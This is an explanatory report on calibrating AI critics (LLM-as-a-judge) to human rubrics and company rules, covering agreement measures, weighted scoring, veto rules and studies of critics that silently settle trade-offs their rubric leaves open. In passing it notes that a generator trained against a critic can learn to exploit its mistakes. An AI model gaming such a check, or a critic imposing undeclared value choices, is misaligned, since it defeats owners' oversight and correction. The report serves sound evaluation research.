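# Calibrating AI critics to human criteria and organisational rules

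## What an AI critic is, and what calibrating it means

An AI critic is a language model that judges another model's output against criteria people have written, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. The model that produced the output is called the generator. Papers and product manuals also call a critic a judge, a grader, a verifier or an evaluator, and the most common name for the practice is "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The full set of criteria the critic receives is called its rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces that word to educational measurement.

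Organisations use critics because people cannot read everything. At Netflix, a generator writes one-sentence explanations of why a member might like a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, report that the generator produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during trials, while human raters read about 300. The critic judged every explanation, so its criteria for a good one had to match the company's.

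The models used in early research on AI critics are long obsolete. In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to point out flaws in summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). That December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using about ten written principles, then trained it on an AI's judgements of which answers were less harmful (*Constitutional AI*). In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with each other (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). But the critics they tested tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. In 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT largely on code in which contractors had planted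 bugs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that did not exist.

### One call, step by step

From here on, this report uses the example of a fictional insurer, with invented customers and numbers. The insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, and a critic checks each reply for accuracy, completeness and brevity. The critic also checks that the assistant follows one company rule, which is never to promise cover, because only a claims handler may decide whether a policy pays out.

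Suppose a customer writes that a washing-machine hose has burst and asks whether the policy will pay for the ruined floor. The assistant drafts: "Yes, you're covered. Send us photos and we'll pay for a new floor." Before the reply goes out, the insurer's software calls the critic. The call starts with a fixed instruction that describes the task and the answer format, followed by the rubric with its four criteria. It then gives the draft and whatever the critic needs to judge it, in this case the customer's question and the policy wording. Without the policy wording, the critic could check accuracy only against what it learned in training. The critic returns a verdict on each criterion and a reason. This draft passes on brevity but fails on completeness, because it leaves out the excess the customer must pay, and fails the company rule, because it says the insurer will pay.

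Netflix's critics have almost exactly this structure. Kong and colleagues use a fixed instruction with a slot for one criterion, add the explanation and the facts about the titles it mentions, and get back a label and a reason. Every explanation must meet three criteria, and each criterion has its own critic. Since nothing else in the prompt changes, adjusting a critic means rewriting the text in the slot.

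Anthropic sells developers a general-purpose AI critic. Its product documentation page *Define outcomes* describes a grader that scores each criterion independently, using a task description and rubric supplied by the developer. The grader works in a separate context window, so it cannot see the generator's working or be swayed by it. The page recommends criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good", on the grounds that vague criteria give noisy results.

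A critic can also compare two outputs and pick the better one, or check an output against a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tried both methods, as well as grading a single answer. Comparison would not help the insurer much in deciding whether to send a reply, since the better of two replies may still promise cover.

### Three uses

A critic can measure quality. The insurer runs it over last month's replies, gets a pass rate, and compares that with the rate for a new version of the assistant. One wrong verdict in a thousand barely changes the pass rate, but errors that are mostly in one direction make it too high or too low.

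An AI critic can also screen drafts before they reach the reader. At Netflix, when an explanation fails, the software adds the critic's reason to the generator's prompt and requests another draft, up to three times. If the last draft also fails, the software shows no explanation. More than 75% of explanations got through. Kong and colleagues also tested more retries on 1,000 explanations with four different generators. The three strong generators had made at least 80% of their possible gain by the third or fourth retry, while the weakest still passed less than half the time after twelve. The critic itself determines these pass rates, so they show improvement in the explanations only to the extent that its judgments are accurate.

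Anthropic's product runs the same loop, with three rounds by default and a maximum of twenty. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 points in the company's own tests. One customer, the writing tool Spiral, scores every draft against its publisher's editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only the drafts that score high enough.

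The remaining use is in training, where the critic's score becomes the reward and the generator is adjusted to increase it. Bai and colleagues did this for harmlessness in 2022. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), one model supplied the reward and stronger models judged the results afterwards. Separate judges matter because a test is circular if the same family of critic both supplies the reward and does the final marking, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out. Stronger judges may still share the training critic's biases. Netflix has not used a critic's score as a training reward, and Kong and colleagues list this as future work.

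### From intent to consequence

People in an organisation have an intent, and someone writes part of it down as a rubric. The critic interprets the rubric and gives a verdict, which is then used to decide what happens to the output. When the critic and its owners disagree, the fault may lie at any of these points, and fixing the wrong one won't resolve the disagreement.

The rubric may leave out something people care about. In its weekly reviews, Netflix kept finding explanations that passed every required criterion but still read as confusing or oddly framed. Making the critic follow the rubric more closely could not fix this, so the company's writing experts had to change the guidelines. Similarly, the insurer's rubric might pass a reply that opens with a claim form number when the customer has just reported a death. People often cannot list such requirements beforehand because their criteria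 shift as they grade, an effect that Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*

A criterion can be included in an AI critic's instructions and still have little effect on its verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) kept medical answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should reverse the verdict. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of pairs for one generator's answers and 32.2% for another's. The critic was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, so the figures are a poor guide to what a large current critic would do. The test is a good one, and any organisation could run it.

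Clearer wording does not necessarily make critics read a criterion the way people meant it either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used five critics, most of them current models, from three companies and found the clauses on which the critics disagreed most. They then had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those clauses. On news summaries, the critics then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with expert raters did not detectably change, so critics can evidently converge on a reading other than the one people meant. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the margin Han and Kim had set in advance.

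*Jagged Judges* (2026) describes the usual check of a critic's verdicts, in which a team compares them with a set of expert-vetted examples and deploys the critic if its accuracy looks sufficient. This shows whether the critic is right on average, but is much weaker evidence of whether a given verdict would stay the same if the critic were asked again or challenged. A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. If the insurer's critic rejects the burst-hose reply as too long, when people rejected it for promising cover, a simple count of matching verdicts still includes it as a success.

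In a revision loop, the critic's reason becomes the generator's next instruction, so a wrong reason leads to the wrong revision. The assistant shortens the reply but leaves the promise in. Kong and colleagues therefore also count how often the critic and the rater reject an explanation for the same reason.

The organisation has to decide what should happen when an output fails, based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At Netflix, members see the bad explanations that a critic passes, while the good ones it rejects are only revised or dropped. So when the company tunes its critics, it gives catching bad explanations three times the weight of passing good ones. The insurer could also put more weight on catching bad replies when the criterion concerns promises of cover, but it would have little reason to for brevity. Netflix can drop explanations that keep failing because viewers will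 not miss them, but a customer with a wet floor needs an answer, so the insurer has to pass replies that keep failing to a person.

### Four measures of agreement

To measure how far a critic's verdicts differ from its owners' judgement, an organisation compares them with reference labels. These are verdicts by chosen people on a sample of outputs. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of models answering questions about statutes, gives a real example. Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's answers against official ones, and a critic judged the same answers. The figures are percentages of all answers.

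| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic: correct** | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| **Critic: incorrect** | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which both give the same verdict: 61.2 + 27.1, or 88.3%.

Fail recall is the share of outputs people rejected that the critic also rejects. Here that is 27.1 out of 28.0, or 97%. Pass recall is the share of outputs people accepted that the critic also accepts, 61.2 out of 72.0, or 85%. So this critic is strict. It lets almost nothing bad through and turns away about one good answer in seven, for instance when an answer is consistent with the facts but short on detail. (The names vary. Kong and colleagues call fail recall "specificity", and Shankar and colleagues call it "coverage".)

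Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for luck. Two raters who each pass most outputs will often agree even if neither reads a word. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In the table the critic passes 62.1% of answers and people pass 72.0%, so chance alone gives 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), about 0.74. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Yan, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, gives 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, and researchers commonly call the next band up substantial.

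Agreement between people on the same task is a more useful yardstick than these bands. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI replies, the critic agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, so the critic had little room to improve.

The agreement rate is the figure people quote most and the easiest to misread. If five in every hundred of the insurer's replies are bad, a critic that passes everything scores 95% agreement and 100% pass recall, but its fail recall and kappa are both zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement with experts ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Without knowing how many outputs were bad in each study, nobody can tell how many bad outputs the critics caught.

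An average across criteria can also hide poor agreement on some of them. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users showing signs of psychosis, the majority vote of three critics reached an overall kappa of 0.74 against the human consensus, but kappa on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. An insurer that saw only the overall figure could miss that its critic judges brevity very well but promises very badly.

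### What "calibrate" means

In machine learning, "calibration" usually concerns confidence. A critic is calibrated in this sense if, when it gives outputs a 0.8 probability of being correct, about 80% of them are correct. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, most of all on difficult tests, though the models were underconfident on easy ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, add that after a change of task a critic can still rank answers properly while its probabilities become unusable. Reliable probabilities matter to an organisation that sends low-confidence cases to a person. Whether the critic judges by the right criteria is a separate problem, and from here on "calibration" has two other meanings.

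One form of calibration is tuning, which means changing the critic until its verdicts agree with people's. At Netflix, the critic first judges example explanations that human raters have already labelled. Where both the critic and the raters rejected an explanation, a second model compares their reasons. Another model then rewrites the criterion based on the critic's wrong verdicts and reasons, and the cycle repeats. Netflix keeps the version that scores best on examples set aside for this purpose.

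The other is statistical correction, which leaves the critic alone and adjusts the number it produces. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why a raw pass rate misleads. Take a critic with a fail recall of 70% and a pass recall of 90%. It overstates quality whenever fewer than 75% of outputs are truly good, and understates it above that point. If both recalls are known, the true rate follows:

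true pass rate = (critic's pass rate + fail recall − 1) / (fail recall + pass recall − 1)

If the strict legal critic above passed 70% of a new batch and its two recalls were unchanged, the corrected pass rate would be about 82%.

Correction fixes the critic's average score but doesn't identify which replies the critic misjudged. An insurer can use it to measure how good its assistant is overall, but needs a better critic to decide whether a particular reply should be sent to a customer. Both kinds of calibration need upkeep, because people's criteria change, a model update can change a critic's verdicts, and a generator trained against a critic can learn to exploit its mistakes.

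## What a written rubric decides and what it leaves open

A critic that checks each criterion separately produces a list of results, and its owners need a way of turning that list into one verdict. The usual way is a weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something a reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, which describes an open-source toolkit for building critics, use the common formula:

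score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here m is the number of criteria, wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the reply does what the criterion describes and 0 otherwise. Any result below 0 counts as 0. Suppose the insurer gives accuracy a weight of 5, completeness 3, brevity 2 and unexplained insurance jargon −2. A reply that is accurate and complete, but long and full of jargon, scores (5 + 3 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. Avoiding jargon prevents a deduction but earns no points. If a rubric lists only things to avoid, the toolkit starts the score at 1 and subtracts from there.

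Because the formula adds up the scores, a reply can make up for a serious failure by passing easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this "compensation". An inaccurate reply that is complete, short and free of jargon still gets 0.5 from the insurer. Equal weights make the problem worse. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a response that gets the capital of France wrong outscores one that answers "Paris", because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing. A rubric can also count one thing several times. In another example from the same paper, three criteria all reward the same recommendation, so a response that makes it passes all three and outscores a more informative one.

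An organisation can check its weights by calculating how much of the full score a reply keeps when it fails one essential criterion and passes everything else. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes this measure and has a panel of experts decide which criteria are essential. If the insurer's experts chose accuracy and completeness, the worst case would be an incomplete reply, which would keep 0.7 of the full score. The paper treats weights as claims about importance that an organisation can test by comparing their order with the panel's ranking of the criteria.

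A criterion's written weight may also differ from its actual influence. Some critics return a degree of confidence on each criterion instead of a yes or no, and they can be far more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the critic's average score for responses that meet the criterion and its average score for those that don't. If the gap were 10 points for brevity and 2 for accuracy, brevity would count five times as much as accuracy under equal weights.

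However, when the gaps were evened out in tests with Mistral-7B, a small and old model, the critic ranked fewer groups of responses entirely correctly. The share fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gap also magnifies its noise. Fan and colleagues count a ranking as correct if responses that meet more criteria come higher, which already assumes that all criteria matter equally.

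Changing the weights usually moves average results only a little. Yang and colleagues kept the critic's verdict on every criterion fixed and derived new weights by having GPT-4.1 compare the criteria two at a time and choose the one that mattered more for the question. On one test set, RubricBench, the better response scored higher in 77.1% of pairs with equal weights and 79.5% with the derived weights. On the set where the derived weights helped most, the share rose from 72.0% to 76.2%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) also varied only the weighting and found no consistent gain. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, the weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10 reflect professional judgement. Tripling the weights of one category at a time at most swapped the third- and fourth-ranked models.

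These are averages over many tasks. Changing a weight affects only some comparisons, and the effects can cancel out. Rough weights may therefore be enough for an insurer choosing between two versions of its assistant, but a verdict on two particular replies can depend entirely on the weights.

### When criteria conflict

Many rubric owners list criteria without weights and ask the critic which reply is better overall. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a variant, implicit aggregation, in which the critic receives all the criteria, labelled by importance, and returns one overall score. In both cases the critic determines how the criteria combine. Netflix can do without some explanations, so it avoids the issue by requiring each one to pass every criterion.

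*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of when a rubric determines a winner. For example, two replies to the customer with the burst hose are both accurate and leave the decision on cover to a claims handler, so the insurer compares them on four other points.

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | A − B | Content-heavy weights | Brevity-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
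| States the excess | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Lists the documents needed | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Uses at most 40 words | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Gives a single next step | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score difference** | | | | **+0.4** | **−0.4** |

The account starts from the differences between the replies, here x = (+1, +1, −1, −1). It then needs the set of weightings that the owners would accept, which Pan and colleagues call W. The weights in each weighting add up to 1 and none is negative, and the owners may add limits, such as a minimum for one criterion. Every weighting w in the set gives a score difference:

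w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Across the whole set, these differences fill an interval. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if the entire interval is above zero, and for B only if it is entirely below. If the insurer would accept both weightings in the table and every weighting between them, the interval runs from −0.4 to +0.4, so the rubric does not determine a winner, however carefully the critic reads the replies.

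The insurer can get a winner by adding a limit on the weights. If it requires the two content criteria to carry at least 60% of the weight together, the difference is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so A wins under every remaining weighting. Adding a limit never overturns a verdict that already held under every weighting, because it only removes weightings. It also can't break an exact tie, where the difference is zero under every weighting.

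If the owners require only that every criterion count for something, one reply beats another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Economists call this Pareto dominance. At the other extreme, a rubric with one fixed set of weights always produces a winner or a tie, though the weights may be more precise than anything the owners decided.

A critic that names a winner when the rubric supports none must be relying on some further premise. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the critic doesn't declare that premise. The term describes only the verdict and what accompanies it, not the model's reasoning or intent.

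### How critics handle conflicts

To see how often this happens, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as adding or comparing numbers and converting units. Each response passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. Software writes the responses and checks them against the criteria, so the criterion results are not in doubt. In one pair, both responses correctly pick 66 as larger than 11. One gives both supporting facts the rubric asks for but exceeds the word limit, while the other stays within the limit but leaves out a fact. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 have a clear winner, 289 are equal on every criterion, and 1,345 are conflicts like this one.

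Six open-weight models, all running without reasoning, first judged the pairs from only a list of which response won each criterion. Under the prompt's rules, they could name a winner only if no criterion favoured the other response, and they could not use weights, priorities or majority votes. All six were right on every pair that had a clear winner or was equal. When criteria favoured different responses, the models still named a winner, at rates from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

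Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the responses and found that many of the choices depended on position. On 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked whichever response came first, both before and after the swap. In total, the six models chose the same response in both orders 577 times, and each time it was the response that won more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote.

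The problem almost disappeared when reasoning was switched on. Three models, two of them from the earlier test, judged every possible combination of results on five criteria, in both orders and three formats. They named a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They also made no mistakes when there was a clear winner or a tie, so they were not simply refusing to choose.

Finally, critics with reasoning read the responses themselves, on 200 conflicts shown in both orders. The table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

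| Critics | What they judged | Rule for conflicts in the prompt | Named a winner on a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models, no reasoning | Criterion results only | Yes | 9% to 81% of 1,345 |
| Three open-weight models, with reasoning | Criterion results only | Yes | 2 of 9,720 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Full responses | Yes | 84 of 400 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | Full responses | Yes | 31 of 400 |
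| GPT-6.1-sol, with reasoning | Full responses | Yes | 0 of 400 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, with reasoning | Full responses | No | 176 of 400 |

The results differ because the critics had different tasks. A critic given the criterion results and a rule only has to apply the rule, and with reasoning even small models do this nearly perfectly. A critic given full responses must also score each criterion correctly, and the two Qwen models were worse at this than GPT-6.1-sol. Without a rule, better reasoning can't help, because the rubric lacks the information needed to choose. The 9% to 81% range is therefore evidence of small models failing to follow instructions, and doesn't reliably indicate how a leading critic would perform.

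In GPT-6.1-sol's last result, by contrast, naming a winner broke no instruction, because the prompt allowed the critic to answer that the rubric did not determine a winner but didn't require it to. The critic had also detected the conflict, since its own scores showed one in all 400 cases. In 119 of them (29.8%) it named a winner without stating any premise for the choice, and 52 of those answers contained no explanation. This prompt also asked for more output than the prompt with the rule, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

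In all 166 cases where GPT-6.1-sol named a winner and one response had won more criteria than the other, it chose the response that had won more. It named a winner 5% of the time when each response won a single criterion, and 96% of the time when the count was four to one. Counting criteria may be a sensible rule, but it makes the verdict depend on how the list is divided. If the insurer's rubric has three lines about style and two about content, a response with better style beats one with better content, and splitting one content line into three would reverse the result.

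The critic stated its premises more often when judging ordinary chatbot replies. The replies came from MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people compare each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then give an overall preference. GPT-6.1-sol, again without a rule, named a winner 36 times when its own scores conflicted, and left out the premise in only six.

### Three questions about one verdict

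An organisation can ask whether its rubric supports a critic's verdict, whether anyone declared the missing premise, and whether the verdict matches the judgement of the critic's owner, the person whose intent it should follow. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the others. For example, a critic may guess its owner's preference correctly without support from the rubric, or apply the rubric perfectly and reach a verdict the owner rejects.

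Pan and colleagues found the second kind of failure on 23 MultiPref pairs where the criteria conflicted and all four raters agreed which reply was better on each criterion. Under the rule stated in the prompt, a critic that scored the replies as the raters did should have named no winner. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. In each of these cases the critic had followed the rule, but it had scored the criteria differently from the raters, and its own scores showed no conflict.

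Another experiment on MultiPref used no AI critic. Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to each rater's own criterion scores and compared the winner with that rater's overall preference. The two disagreed in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When the average of the other three raters' scores replaced the rater's own, disagreements rose to 780 (28.8%). Using just one other rater's scores gave a similar figure on a smaller set, so averaging was not the cause. The 0.6% may be too low, since people who already prefer a reply may score it higher on every criterion. Even so, the experiment shows that a perfectly applied rule can give the wrong answer for a person when the scores are not their own, as is the case with an AI critic.

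People score the same criterion differently partly because its wording is imprecise. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has no sharp boundary. Weighting the criteria resolves neither problem. For example, "complete" might mean that a reply answers the customer's question, or that it covers everything the policy says about water damage. Even after the insurer picks one meaning, some replies will be borderline.

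HUMAINE, a larger collection of human judgements, shows the effect of declaring a premise more clearly. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to talk to two anonymous chatbots side by side on topics of their choosing. Participants picked the better chatbot, or called a tie, overall and on task performance, communication style, flow of the interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. Preferences differed by age. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Anyone calibrating a critic to overall preference therefore has to choose whose preference it should match.

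Pan and colleagues tested rules on 30,425 of these comparisons. The Pareto rule named a winner in 78.0% of them. They then assumed that every criterion carries between 20% and 40% of the weight. Under that assumption, a chatbot that wins three criteria and loses one wins overall, because its wins carry at least 60% of the weight and its loss at most 40%. With two wins, one loss and a tie, the wins might carry only 40% and the loss might carry just as much, so the rule still names no winner. Fixed equal weights would decide that case too. They also counted how often each kind of verdict went against the person's own overall choice, excluding overall ties.

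| Result on the four criteria | Verdicts | Against the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Better on at least one, worse on none | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three wins, one loss | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two wins, one loss, one tie | 2,002 | 13.1% |

The more a verdict depends on the added premise, the more often it is wrong for the person concerned. This is hard to see in the overall error rate. With the 20% to 40% limits, total disagreement is only 1.0%, because the easy cases vastly outnumber the conflicts. An organisation that adds a premise should therefore separately check the verdicts that depend on it.

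Limits can also express a priority without fixing exact weights. In another version, trust, ethics and safety could carry up to 55% of the weight, while no other criterion could exceed 40%. This rule still let three wins outweigh one loss on style, but gave no verdict in the 238 cases where the loss was on safety. It made 14 fewer errors and decided slightly fewer comparisons.

Owners who can't say what limits they want could judge a few example pairs and let software work out which weightings fit. Pan and colleagues simulated this with up to four conflicting pairs from each of 80 MultiPref raters. The method added only 110 verdicts, and 15% of those with a clear human preference contradicted it. No weighting fitted the choices of two raters.

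### People do this too

People also settle trade-offs without stating a rule, and Pan and colleagues' own data support this. In seven of the 23 MultiPref conflicts where four raters agreed on which response each criterion favoured, they still gave opposite overall verdicts. In four of those seven, raters disagreed overall despite giving identical scores on every criterion, including the strength of each preference. An insurer that replaced its critic with a team of reviewers would still have unstated trade-offs, and these would probably differ between reviewers.

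Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer a similar objection, that people and institutions also settle the meaning of ambiguous words all the time. They argue that a model applies its interpretation at a much larger scale, and that people are perhaps more likely to take its answer as final. They add that institutions usually settle meanings through procedures that have named authors and a way to appeal, and that models lack such procedures.

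Scale is the most convincing of these points when applied to AI critics. If two reviewers weigh brevity against completeness differently, they will disagree on some replies, and the insurer can notice that its rubric is missing something. A single critic may lean the same way on every reply, leaving no disagreement to notice. The argument about finality is weaker where a person reviews what the critic rejects, as at the insurer. An organisation can fix the lack of procedures by making someone responsible for the trade-offs and giving staff a way to challenge them.

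So the objection holds against any demand that critics make no choices the rubric leaves open. Many of those choices will be harmless, and some will be what the owners would have wanted. But owners can't approve or correct a trade-off they don't know about, and they may not notice when a new model makes it differently. Asking the critic to explain its choices only partly helps because, as Rao and Callison-Burch warn, models' explanations are rationalisations after the fact.

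Pan and colleagues recommend that the critic score each criterion, ordinary software combine the scores using a declared rule, and the owners record any premise they add. On 700 MultiPref pairs, each judged in both orders, this changed seven of Qwen3-8B's verdicts and none of Qwen3.8-27B's, because the prompt had already given both critics the rule. For a critic that already follows the rule, the benefit is a clear record of what produced each verdict. However, someone has to handle the cases the rule leaves open, which made up 22% of the HUMAINE comparisons under the Pareto rule.

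### Synthetic tasks and pass-or-fail criteria

TradeoffBench shows that silent value completion happens, but not how common it is in ordinary use. Its tasks are artificial, and the proportion of conflicts depends on how Pan and colleagues generated the responses. The study included only one leading model, and the MultiPref test with unanimous raters had just 23 conflicts.

Pass-or-fail criteria also make some conflicts look harder than they are. A reply one word over the limit fails just as one 300 words over does, although most people would gladly accept an extra word to include a fact that would otherwise be left out. Graded criteria would capture the difference, and the formal account allows for them. But the owners would then have to decide how many extra words are as bad as one omitted fact, which is another trade-off.

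Critics may also apply graded criteria less exactly than pass-or-fail ones. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, which was pass-or-fail, and between 38% and 58% of the time on four graded criteria, where it was usually within one level. Because only one criterion was pass-or-fail, the gap may come from what the criteria assess as much as from their format.

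The formal account also assumes that enough advantages on other criteria can make up for any failure, so the insurer's ban on promising cover needs to be a separate rule that isn't weighed against them.

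## Organisational rules that a critic may not trade away

A governance constraint is an organisational or legal rule that no score on other criteria can outweigh. If a reply breaks the insurer's ban on promising cover, for example, its accuracy and brevity cannot make up for that.

Giving the rule a very large weight can block violations at first, but the rule loses influence as the team adds other criteria. Suppose the insurer sends replies that score at least 0.8, and its weighted sum gives 10 to "does not promise cover", 5 to accuracy, 3 to completeness and 2 to brevity. A reply that promises cover but passes everything else scores 10 / 20, or 0.5, so the insurer doesn't send it. Over the next year, the team adds criteria for tone, links and reading level, with a combined weight of 30. If the same reply passes those too, it scores 40 / 50, or 0.8, and the insurer sends it even though the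 rule's weight is still 10.

In general, let W be the weight of the rule, S the total weight of the other criteria and t the pass mark. A reply that breaks only this rule passes if

S / (W + S) ≥ t, which is the same as S ≥ tW / (1 − t)

For any finite W and any pass mark below 1, a large enough S lets a reply pass despite breaking the rule. With a weight of 100, this happens once the other criteria add up to 400. Comparisons have the same weakness, because a reply that promises cover beats one that doesn't as soon as its advantages on the other criteria add up to more than W.

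With a veto, the software first rejects any reply that the critic has marked as breaking the rule and calculates a score only for the rest, so adding criteria can't reverse a rejection. The insurer could instead raise W whenever someone adds a criterion, but then the rule holds only as long as somebody remembers to do so. A pass mark of 1 would also block every violation, but it would make brevity a veto too.

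### Precedence, minimum scores and referral

An organisation with several firm rules also has to decide what happens when they conflict, and one way is to rank them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, since replaced) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions at five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The model gathers the instructions that might apply, then drops any that conflict with a higher level or that a later message at the same level replaces. Nobody in the conversation can override a root rule. A user can override a guideline implicitly (asking for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing) but has to override a user-level default explicitly.

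Ranks don't add up as weights do, so even a hundred user requests can't outrank one root rule. But a ranking can't settle a conflict between two rules at the top. Under the 2025 version, the model should then default to inaction, which is sensible when acting would be dangerous. Inaction suits the insurer less well if a second firm rule requires an answer within the hour for every customer with an emergency. If the only available draft promises cover, holding it back breaks the second rule, so the insurer needs a person to take over.

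Minimum scores suit criteria that come in degrees. The insurer might require at least 0.7 on completeness and reject any reply that scores lower, however well it does on other criteria. If a reply meets the minimum, its completeness is weighed along with the other criteria.

### How sure the critic has to be

A reply that breaks the rule gets vetoed, but a critic can seldom establish with certainty that a reply does. For example, "You should be fine" may or may not be a promise. The insurer can work out how probable a violation must be to justify a veto by comparing the harm from blocking an acceptable reply with the harm from letting a violation through.

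Let p be the probability that the reply breaks the rule, a the cost of rejecting a good reply, and b the cost of sending a bad one. Sending the reply costs pb on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p)a. Rejecting is cheaper when

pb > (1 − p)a, which rearranges to p > a / (a + b)

If a needless rejection does the insurer 1 unit of harm through delay and a wrongful promise does 19, the insurer should reject any reply with more than a 1 / 20, or 5%, chance of containing a wrongful promise. That includes a reply that is 94% likely to be fine. When the critic judges brevity, the two mistakes might do about the same harm, which would put the threshold at 50%.

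The insurer can also refer a draft to a person. Suppose a claims handler always judges drafts correctly, and reading one counts as a loss of 0.5 units. Sending a draft has an expected loss of 19p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is above 2.6%. Rejecting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is below 50%. The insurer would therefore send replies below 2.6%, refer those between 2.6% and 50%, and reject the rest. If reading a draft counted as a loss of more than 0.95 units, referral would never be worthwhile.

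These costs bring back a trade-off, though a different one from that in the weighted sum. They determine how much evidence of a violation the insurer needs to block a reply, and the reply's other merits play no part. The insurer still has to choose a finite cost for a wrongful promise. If the cost were infinite, the threshold would fall to zero and no reply would go out, because a critic is never completely sure that a reply contains no violation.

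The calculation also depends on the critic's probabilities being reliable. The insurer can check this by having people read a sample of the replies the critic rated below the threshold.

### Company rulebooks as a source of criteria

OpenAI's current Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, combines firm limits with five values that call for judgement: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around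 five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

A rule that users cannot override in one edition of a specification may become a default they can override in the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines and the order of authority essentially unchanged, but the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions had moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but also reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice. A company that had copied the rule into its critic as a veto would now be stricter than OpenAI.

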